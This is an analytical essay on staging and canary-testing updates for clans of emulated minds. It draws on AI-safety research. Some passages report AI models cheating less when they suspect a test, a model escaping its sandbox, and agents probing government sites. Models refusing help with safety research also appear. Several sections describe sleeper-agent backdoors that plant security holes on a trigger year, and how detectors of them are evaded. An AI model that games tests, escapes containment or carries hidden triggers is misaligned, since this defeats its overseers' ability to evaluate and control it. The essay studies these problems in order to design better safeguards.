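Waiting can also be dangerous when the update is a cure. If the number of copies holding a bad idea doubles every ten minutes, the idea will spread to the whole clan before an 8.8-hour trial of the cure ends. The clan could instead test the cure for a few minutes on copies that already hold the idea, since they have the most to gain.

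### Tests that nobody can hurry

Fast canaries save time only if everything they deal with is fast too. A human customer who takes a week to answer a letter keeps a typical em waiting for 19 subjective years. An update that changes how copies treat humans may therefore take a calendar month to test. For the update in the example, a 30-day wait would lose three days of output instead of 53 minutes.

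Physical processes also limit how quickly an update can be tested. Hanson notes that crossing a city would seem very slow to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. If an update changes how copies design bridges, nobody can confirm that it works until somebody builds a bridge and it carries traffic. According to Overcoming Bias, fields that depend only moderately on physical processes can spend more to make up for the delay. A clan might, for instance, run 100 building sites at once to see rare mistakes sooner, but it would still have to wait a year to see how a year of aging affects concrete.

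Simulated customers could answer at full speed, but they might not react as real people do. It would be safer to release such an update first to copies that work only with other ems, and to hold it back from copies that serve humans until the slower results from real customers arrive.

### When staging pays

Let p be the chance that an update would ruin the whole clan, a the share of that loss that staging prevents, and L what ruin would cost the clan. Let b be the update's benefit as a share of output, D the delay, and R the ground lost to rivals. Leaving aside the cost of running the test, staging pays the clan if

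p × a × L > b × D + R.

Suppose that ruin would mean losing a month of output, that staging prevents 80 percent of that loss, and that being late loses no business. Waiting 8.8 hours to release an update that adds 10 percent to output is then worthwhile if the update has more than about a 1 in 660 chance of ruining the clan.

If the chance is 1 percent, staging saves 5.8 hours of output on average and loses 0.88. But suppose a customer promises a contract worth ten hours of output to whichever clan has the new version first. The clan now loses more by staging than it saves, so it will skip staging if it cares only about its own profits.

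Society should still want the clan to wait. If one clan loses the contract, another wins it, so R largely cancels out. Society also has to count the harm that a ruined clan does to others, such as customers whose payments stop or neighbouring clans that catch the failure. If H is that harm and B is the update's benefit to everyone, including customers, the condition for society is

p × a × (L + H) > B × D.

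In the example, even if H is zero and customers gain as much from the update as the clan does, society saves 5.8 hours of output and gives up about 1.8. The two conditions differ most when the gain from being first is large and outsiders bear most of the damage.

### Racing to be first

Shulman thinks competition could leave clans unable to afford caution if their wages barely cover their hardware. It could also force everyone to adopt a change to the emulation software that raises productivity, even if the change also raises the risk of insanity or altered values. Countries might drop their own rules to avoid falling behind a country with looser ones.

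How far this applies to staging depends on how long the wait is. A clan with a day's rent in savings could wait through an 8.8-hour trial even if its rivals had driven up the price of hardware. It would need much larger reserves for a 30-day trial.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams.

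Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε becomes ε/µ more likely to win. Winning is worth se more to it than another team's win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, an average loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that is more than 1. The following table uses the model's formulas with µ set at 2, so the gap in skill between two teams can be up to twice as large as the gap in safety.

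| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them generally make disaster more likely, although extra teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

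The model is of a single race in which one disaster ruins everyone. But a bad update might ruin only the clan that rushed it, leaving rivals that waited better off.

### Letting someone else go first

If an update that harms one clan is likely to harm another, which is far from certain, each would prefer to watch the other try it first. Chamley and Gale studied a similar problem in 1994. In their model, according to Ohio State University's notes on *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, some firms have the opportunity to make a risky investment that looks profitable. Having this opportunity is a sign of good times, so a firm that invests reveals good news to the rest. Each firm with the opportunity would like to see how many others invest before it commits, but later profits are worth less.

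When waiting is tempting enough, each firm invests with the probability that makes the others indifferent between investing and waiting. The losses from delay then cancel the gains from watching one another, so average profits are the same as if the firms couldn't watch at all. Very large groups of patient firms almost never make a bad investment, but they sometimes miss a good one.

A simpler version, in which clans learn from results, shows how long the wait could be. Suppose two clans can each install an update that has a 90 percent chance of adding 10 days of output and a 10 percent chance of losing 50. Installing it immediately is worth 4 days on average. A clan that lets the other go first and copies it only if all goes well gets 9 days on average, less 0.85 percent for each subjective year of delay. Because each year of delay reduces the gain so little, each clan in equilibrium installs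 the update with a probability of only about 0.7 percent per subjective year. On average, about 73 subjective years, or 27 days, pass before either clan tries it, and by then the economy has nearly doubled.

Canary copies largely solve this problem. If each clan can first try the update on 0.1 percent of its copies, and the trial always reveals any defect, going first risks 0.05 days of output instead of 50. Each clan then has about a 94 percent chance of starting a trial immediately.

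Whether rivals race or wait depends on what the first to move gains. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, studied two firms where the first to invest wins market share and the second learns from the first. The firms either rush to invest first or enter a war of attrition, in which each tries to outwait the other. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that fear of a rival can make waiting less valuable, but also that two competing firms may both wait longer than a single firm would. Clans would probably rush to install an update that wins contracts and delay one that only prevents a rare fault.

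### What AI developers did in 2026

Competition didn't stop OpenAI from slowing down in 2026. It paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused again, for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). That pause lasted 11 days (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

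OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting on 3 September with selected cybersecurity and business customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 followed nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

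On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait resembles an observation window because it gives people time to examine a model before it can influence later ones.

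The training delay was a real sacrifice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He was prepared to wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). The company's shares also rose on news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

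In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing all AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

These decisions show that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that developers will wait before anything has gone wrong, because both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. They also provide little evidence about clans that earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. Such clans would be much less able to wait than Anthropic, which was worth about $1.3 trillion when it announced its delay.

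### Sharing results, common rules and liability

Clans could share the results of their canary trials. In the earlier example, the two clans gain a combined 8 days of output if each waits for the other, but about 12.9 days if they draw lots and one installs the update immediately. The second clan could therefore pay the first for taking the risk. But a clan might hide a bad result and let its rival make the same mistake, so outsiders would have to observe the trials. The race model also suggests that clans should publish the harms they found but not how much the update improved their work, since a clan that learns how close its rivals are may cut its own tests short.

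A common rule would stop clans from gaining ground by skipping the wait. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that he calls law "the only way to ensure universal compliance". David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb its fixed costs more easily than small ones. Voluntary agreements carry a legal risk. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating illegally to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

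A rule for fast minds would need to measure the wait in subjective time or completed work wherever the test allows it. A sixty-day wait would last about 164 subjective years for a typical em, and the economy would double twice in that time. The rule should also give clans different installation dates. If they all installed an update as soon as the wait ended, any defect the trials missed would affect every clan at once.

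Liability would make a clan pay for the harm it does to others, so it would include H in its calculation. Hanson expects clans to be responsible for their members' debts, which would give the whole clan a reason to restrain a reckless project. But a clan ruined by its own update couldn't pay, so it would have to buy insurance or leave a deposit before the release. An insurer could charge more for an update that had skipped its canary trial. If the prize for being first were large enough, the clan might still skip the trial and pay the higher premium.

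## Whether a few copies can speak for the rest

An insurer that offers a discount for a canary trial has to decide how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a clan gives an update to 1,000 canary copies and none of them fails. Even if the update ruins one copy in 500, there was about a 14 percent chance of that result.

### What a clean trial rules out

If each copy independently fails with probability p, the chance that n canaries all survive is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean trial becomes. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean trial would happen only 5 percent of the time:

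(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if 1,000 canaries all survive, the clan can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3 percent. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a clan of a million, or 3 million in a clan of a billion. To rule out more than 100 failures with the same confidence, the smaller clan would need 30,000 canaries and the larger one 30 million.

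*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use this rule, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983, instead of assuming that a technique is safe because it has harmed nobody yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they watched. If a canary copy fails in a way that researchers don't measure, they will count it as a success.

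The bound is pessimistic, and the likely failure rate may be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that basing decisions on cautious bounds can backfire, and recommend combining the trial with what is already known. For example, a clan's experience with similar updates might count as 10,000 earlier trials with one failure. After 1,000 more trials without a failure, it would estimate a failure rate of one in 11,000, or about 90 failures in a million copies. If it planned for the bound of 3,000 failures instead, it might reject a cure that would save 500 copies. But past experience is a poor guide to a completely new kind of update.

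### Small changes and false alarms

Some copies will fail even without the update, so the clan often has to detect a rise in failures rather than a first failure. It then needs to compare canaries with unexposed copies. If the failure rate is p₁ without the update and p₂ with it, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, called the test's power. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent, the clan needs about 2,300 canaries and 2,300 unexposed copies. With 1,000 in each group, the power is only about 45 percent, so the clan would probably miss the doubling. Detecting rarer failures takes far more copies, with a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent requiring about 23,500 in each group.

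The clan could use fewer canaries by comparing them with the other copies. If it knows the ordinary failure rate precisely, about 1,000 canaries are enough to detect the rise from 1 to 2 percent. But comparing newly started canaries with long-running copies is risky, as it is with ordinary programs.

Every extra measure adds a chance of a false alarm. If a harmless update has a 5 percent chance of failing each of 12 independent measures, it has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one. The clan can keep the overall chance to at most 5 percent by limiting each measure's chance to one-twelfth of that, because the overall chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The stricter limit raises the required sample from 2,300 to about 4,050 in each group.

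Checking the results repeatedly causes the same problem. If the clan tests one measure ten times as results come in, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each test, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 percent. With 12 independent measures, each tested ten times, it rises to about 92 percent. Allowing only about 1 percent at each of the ten tests brings the total for one measure back to 5 percent. The clan can use these strict limits only for subtle changes, such as a slight loss of honesty, and still stop immediately if canaries start having breakdowns.

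### What identity changes

These calculations assume that canaries fail independently, which copies of one mind may not do. If the results of any two canaries have a correlation of r, the variance of their average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, just as the variance of a clan's losses did. The n canaries are therefore worth only

n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones.

| Correlation between canaries | What 1,000 canaries are worth | What 1 million canaries are worth |
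|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Adding canaries hardly helps once their number is well above 1/r. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to how much a clean trial proves. Even so, 1,000 highly correlated canaries can't justify a bound of 0.3 percent.

Correlation among the canaries matters less if the rest of the clan shares whatever makes them alike. Suppose an update conflicts with a habit that every copy inherited from the template, and disables any copy within an hour. The canaries' results are perfectly correlated, so testing 1,000 of them reveals no more than testing one. But one is enough, because the other copies have the same habit. A single canary can show what will happen to a billion copies if the failure depends only on the mind itself.

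Now suppose the update harms only copies whose customers lie to them. If all 1,000 canaries spend the trial working for one honest customer, they will all do well, and the clan will learn nothing about copies with dishonest customers. The correlation is harmful here because the canaries share a circumstance that other copies don't.

To separate the two cases, let σ_C² be the variance in results that comes from circumstances, and σ_E² the variance between copies in the same circumstances. Effects of the template don't matter here, since every copy has them. If the clan divides n canaries equally among k randomly chosen circumstances, its error in predicting the average result for the whole clan has a variance of

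σ_C²/k + σ_E²/n.

Adding canaries to the same circumstance reduces only the second term. If the two sources of variance are equal, 1,000 canaries in one circumstance are about as informative as two independent canaries, while 100 canaries in 100 different circumstances are as informative as 100. Placing ten canaries in each of those 100 circumstances takes ten times as many copies but raises the equivalent number to only about 182.

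The rule of three also applies to circumstances. If copies work in 300 randomly chosen circumstances without a failure, the clan can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of circumstances always cause a failure. Running a thousand copies in each circumstance wouldn't improve that bound.

A clan can find out whether its failures depend more on circumstances or on chance by starting two copies from the same saved state in each of several hundred circumstances. If the two copies tend to fail together, the circumstances are probably the cause. If usually only one of them fails, chance matters more.

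The clan can then decide how many canaries to put in each circumstance. If setting up a circumstance takes *a* times as many resources as running one copy in it, and results from copies in the same circumstance have a correlation of *r*, the best number of copies per circumstance is about √[*a*(1 − *r*)/*r*]. With an *a* of 9, that is three copies if *r* is 0.5 and nine if *r* is 0.1.

### Groups that are too similar

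In *Help Me Imagine*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers how much copies could learn from one another. He asks readers to imagine belonging to a close community of fifty to a few hundred people who live and work together. In this scenario, someone made 100 exact copies of the community five years ago, including its homes and workplaces, and spread them around the world. Each copy has slightly different customers and surroundings.

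Members might prefer to ignore the other communities, or they might want to know which working methods had succeeded there, how many copies of their own marriage had lasted, and what those couples fought about. To make the comparisons more relevant, they might even reorganise their work at the same time as the others, watch the same films and eat the same dinners.

Hanson points out that communities can be too similar to learn from each other. An exact copy of a community, doing the same things, may teach its members only that their actions aren't random. Communities can also grow so different that one's experience is of little use to another. He doesn't know where the best balance lies, and in the post he asks for readers' intuitions rather than reporting evidence.

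A canary trial needs a similar balance. If ten of the communities adopt an update and the other 90 don't, the comparison works best when the communities resemble one another but each deals with a wide range of customers. The clan should count communities as well as people. If each community has 100 members who share friends and customers, a trial in ten communities may provide about as much evidence as a number of independent canaries closer to ten than to 1,000.

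Communities that compare notes during a trial can also change its result. In one of Hanson's examples, a husband doesn't mind that his wife stayed late at a party until he learns that most of his copies were angry about it. A canary may likewise become unhappy with an update after hearing that others are. The clan should therefore keep ordinary results from the canaries until the trial ends, but still warn them of any serious danger.

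### Which copies to choose

Volunteers may differ from the copies they represent. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that copies might join an experiment because they support its aim, because they will get a pleasant retirement afterwards, or because they regard the other copies as themselves. If every copy had just started from the same saved state, nearly all would probably give the same answer, so asking for volunteers would introduce little bias. If the copies had spent years apart, those who volunteered might be unusually bold or short of money.

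Suppose an update causes 1 percent of the boldest tenth of the clan to fail and 5 percent of everyone else. If the clan tested the update only on bold volunteers, it would predict a failure rate of 1 percent, but the overall rate would be 4.6 percent. Adding more bold volunteers would only make the clan more confident in the wrong estimate. Choosing canaries by lot from the whole clan, as far as consent allows, would be better.

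Fresh copies are convenient to test because the clan can start identical pairs of them, but they can't show how an update affects someone with thirty years of separate habits. Similarly, copies that write software can't show how the update affects copies that care for patients. The clan should test copies of every common age and job, and weight the results by how many copies belong to each group.

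Dividing the canaries this way means the clan can conclude less about each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can apply the rule of three separately to patients of different ages or genders. If 1,000 canaries spread evenly across ten jobs all survive, the bound is 0.3 percent for all the canaries together but 3 percent for each job.

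### Copies that know they are being tested

A canary that knows it is being watched may behave differently from the copies it represents. AI developers already face this problem, because many models can recognise tests. Researchers often measure this ability with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing would score 0.5. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) then tested 12 models on 746 records of tests and real use, and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading developers scored highest in its family.

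These scores come from asking models directly, which may make them more suspicious. The style of the model that produced a real conversation also explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, so some conversations looked like tests for reasons unrelated to testing.

Models that suspect they are being tested often don't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. Anyone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

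Looking inside a model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, but none of their methods worked reliably. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that internal activity could distinguish tests from real conversations in all six models they studied but hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. They also note that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

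Models sometimes behave better when they are aware of being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of behaviour, cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study of ten mostly older models, in which telling them that their answers might be monitored changed how often they followed a rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they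 said they were being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make results worse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test and the real cases were only roughly comparable.

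A clan therefore can't correct for canaries' awareness of the trial by assuming that they always behave a little too well. A larger trial doesn't solve the problem either. If 60 percent of canaries recognise the trial and behave perfectly while the rest fail at a rate of 5 percent, the measured rate will be about 2 percent however many canaries take part.

Canaries doing their ordinary jobs should have fewer clues that they are being tested than AI models in artificial tests, because their customers and deadlines are real. The main clue would be the update itself. The clan could hide it by giving unexposed copies a harmless update that takes just as long to install, and by monitoring every copy in the same way. Canaries and unexposed copies would then be equally likely to suspect a test, unless the real update changed how suspicious the canaries were.

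When the clan does need a simulation, realistic details help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method in which models judged that they were being tested about as often in simulation as in real use. The method's predictions were more accurate than those based on earlier real use in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace that the best model could distinguish from real work only 62 percent of the time when it contained everyday tasks. Models recognised the simulation more easily when the tasks gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so the most important tests may also be the hardest to disguise.

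### A plan that varies circumstances

Souly and colleagues also show how to test which circumstances affect behaviour. They varied four factors across their scenarios: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work might lead to the model's own replacement, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. They found no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help, mainly because of the purpose of the research.

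A clan of a million could choose canaries from ten jobs, four lengths of time since copying, three workloads and two kinds of company (familiar colleagues or strangers), which makes 240 combinations. Five canaries in each would mean exposing 1,200 copies, or 0.12 percent of the clan. Each canary should have an unexposed twin in similar circumstances, and the five in each combination should get different work so that they don't all meet the same customer. The following table shows what the clan could conclude if no canaries failed and their results were independent.

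| Canaries considered | Number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Those with one kind of company | 600 | 0.5% |
| Those with one workload | 400 | 0.75% |
| Those of one age | 300 | 1% |
| Those in one job | 120 | 2.5% |
| Those in one combination | 5 | 45% |

The plan would reveal a flaw that affects every thirty-year-old accountant who deals with strangers under deadline pressure. If the flaw affected only one in ten of them, the five canaries would have a 41 percent chance of revealing it. The clan should therefore put more canaries in the combinations that worry it most. It also has to weight the results before predicting a rate for the whole clan, since some combinations will be much more common than others.

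The clan should assign copies to circumstances at random where possible, because copies that chose to work with strangers may already differ from those that didn't. Karnofsky imagines paying New Yorkers to make copies of themselves that move to Chicago, an experiment that would be nearly impossible with ordinary people. A clan could start several copies from one saved state and send each to a different job.

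No list of factors will include everything that matters. The clan could add a second group of canaries, drawn at random from ordinary work. These canaries would probably encounter any common circumstance the planners had overlooked. Each later stage should add new circumstances as well as more copies.

A small group of canaries can miss failures that happen only in rare circumstances. If one workday in 10,000 involves an emergency, 1,000 randomly chosen canaries have about a 10 percent chance of meeting one in a day, while a clan of a million meets about 100. The clan would have to watch about 300,000 copies for a day to observe 30 emergencies. If it staged 30 instead and no canary failed, it could be 95 percent confident that copies fail in at most about 10 percent of emergencies, which would mean up to about ten failures a day across the clan. Since canaries might recognise a staged emergency,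 the clan should also send some of them to work where real emergencies are common.

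## Whether failures appear while anyone is watching

If an update takes a month to harm copies, a clan that watches its canaries for only a week won't see the harm, even if the canaries cover every job, age and workload.

### How much a short window misses

Suppose that the people running a trial recognise every failure as soon as it begins. Their chance of detecting a fault is then the share of faults whose onset, the moment when harm begins, falls inside the observation window. If onset times follow an exponential distribution with an average of m days, a window of W days catches a share of

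1 − e^(−W/m).

If faults take an average of 100 days to appear, a 7-day window catches about 7 percent of them and a 30-day window about 26 percent. To catch 90 percent, the clan would have to watch for about 230 days (100 × ln 10).

A week without trouble is therefore weak evidence that an update has no such fault. If the clan first put the chance of a fault at 1 percent, that week should lower its estimate only to 0.93 percent.

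These figures assume that a fault strikes every copy after the same delay, so 1,000 canaries reveal no more than one. If each copy had its own exponentially distributed delay, about 68 of the 1,000 would fail within the week, the first probably within hours. More canaries can make up for a short window when delays vary this widely, but not when every copy stays healthy for the first month.

Releasing in stages allows a little more time to watch for faults. If the clan spends a week each at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, its earliest canaries will have had the update for 21 days before everyone gets it. That raises the share of faults caught to about 19 percent, if someone is still watching those canaries in the third week.

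### What a fault may be waiting for

A delayed fault may depend on how long a copy has run, what the date is, how much of something harmful the copy has absorbed, or how many other copies have changed.

The Boeing 787 had a fault that appeared only after 248 days of continuous power. According to a US safety directive in the Federal Register (2015), a software counter in each generator control unit then overflowed, and the unit went into failsafe mode. The counter probably ticked every hundredth of a second, since such a counter would overflow at 2³¹ after 248.6 days. If a crew had powered up all four main units at the same time, all four would have failed at the same time, even in flight, and the aircraft would have lost all AC power. Having four units gave no protection because they all ran the same software. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing.

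A fault triggered by the date affects old and new copies alike. On 31 December 2008, an estimated one million Zunes, Microsoft's portable media players, stopped working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009). Microsoft's *30GB Zune issues noted today, related to time and the leap year* (2008) attributed the failure to a bug in the clock software of the 30-gigabyte model, which mishandled the last day of a leap year. The model dated from 2006, so even the oldest players had never reached the end of a leap year. Microsoft learned of the failure from its customers, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Says Leap Year Bug Caused Zune Failures*.

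The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) once looked like a clear example of harm from cumulative exposure. In the APPROVe trial, 1,287 people took it daily and 1,299 took a placebo. In 2005, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 people on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on the placebo. They wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months.

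The journal corrected that claim a year later. NEJM (2006) quotes its statistical consultant as saying the data could not show that a course shorter than 18 months was safe. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk did not change substantially over time. Another trial, *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Rofecoxib in Colorectal Cancer* (2007), found harm among patients treated for a median of only 7.4 months.

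The risk from rofecoxib may therefore have begun early but gone unnoticed for years because the events were rare. At the trial's average rates, one week would have produced about 0.4 events in the drug group and 0.2 in the placebo group. A clan could solve that problem by using more canaries. With 100,000 copies in each group, the same rates would produce about 29 events in the exposed group and 15 in the control group in a week.

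Doxorubicin, a cancer drug that damages the heart, is a better example of harm that builds up. In *Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin*, Swain, Whaley and Ewer analysed 630 patients who received 50 milligrams per square metre of body surface every three weeks. They estimated that 0.2 percent had developed heart failure by the third dose, 5 percent by the eighth, 16 percent by the tenth and 48 percent by the fourteenth, though few patients received that much. Giving three doses to more patients would have revealed little about the risk at fourteen. Scans of how well the heart was pumping didn't accurately predict who would develop heart failure, either. Screening violent footage might affect copies in a similar way, with little visible harm until late.

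Clear cases of a fault that depends on scale are hard to find, but a simple calculation shows how one could arise. Suppose an update makes copies susceptible to a rumour, and each affected copy would convert two others on average if the whole clan had the update. When only 10 percent have it, scattered through the clan, nine in ten listeners are immune. Each affected copy then converts an average of only 0.2 others, and the rumour dies out however long the trial lasts. The rumour can keep spreading only when more than half the clan has the update, because each affected copy then converts more than one other on average.

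*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example with two classes of AI agent. A failure would die out within either class alone, but each class also affects the other, and the failure's reproduction number across both is 1.092, which is above 1, so it spreads. Anyone who tested the two classes separately would conclude that both were safe.

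### Delays that somebody planted

An attacker could also build a delayed failure into a mind. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the instructions gave it as 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and training on inputs designed to provoke the behaviour could teach the models to hide it better.

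Anthropic then found an easy way to detect the planted behaviour. Researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", and again followed by "no". They used the difference between the two recordings as a scale to score other prompts. A prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time. The best of 1,000 random scales reached 95.3 percent, so the behaviour evidently left a very large trace. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how the researchers had planted it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

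Later studies found that some triggers are much harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that read internal activity did well on a simple trigger but worse on a complex one. An attacker can also train a model to evade such detectors. The study's own method, which doesn't rely on patterns of activity, still caught a model trained this way. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French when given a certain Latin phrase. Throughout its middle and late layers, the usual detectors still classified the text as English, although the signal that would cause the switch was already there.

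*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for triggers in a model's file without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but it failed in all 16 cases where an attacker who knew the method had arranged the weight changes to mislead it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, searched for hidden behaviours without needing to know what they were. They trained a second model to match a suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. The second model had never learned the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts didn't trigger it. The models also differed on prompts merely related to a trigger, which gave the researchers a clue about where to look. However,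 they had deliberately included a few such prompts, assuming that any large collection would contain some. The method might miss a trigger unlike anything in the collection.

A clan could scan each update this way before release, without waiting for the trigger. But most of the scans were for behaviour that researchers had planted, and an accidental fault might leave a fainter trace. A counter that overflows after 248 days would probably leave no trace in the mind's activity until it overflowed.

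### Keeping some copies ahead

The following table shows how far five other remedies help with each kind of fault.

| Remedy | Running time | Calendar date | Cumulative exposure | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently older canaries | Gives warning | No help | Gives warning | No help |
| Faster canaries | Give warning if the fault follows the copy's own time | No help | Give warning if the exposure speeds up too | No help |
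| Simulated dates | No help | Give warning for the dates tried | No help | No help |
| Staggered starts | Spread the failures out | No help | Spread the failures out | No help |
| Reserve that is never updated | Survives a fault in the update | Survives a fault in the update | Survives a fault in the update | Survives a fault in the update |

A clan that waited 230 days before every release would hardly ever update. It could instead release each update after a short trial and keep its canaries permanently ahead, for example by starting them 30 days before the rest and giving them every update 30 days earlier. If a fault takes 248 days to appear, the canaries will fail on day 248 and everyone else will have 30 days to prepare. The lead only has to be long enough to find a remedy, however long the fault takes to appear.

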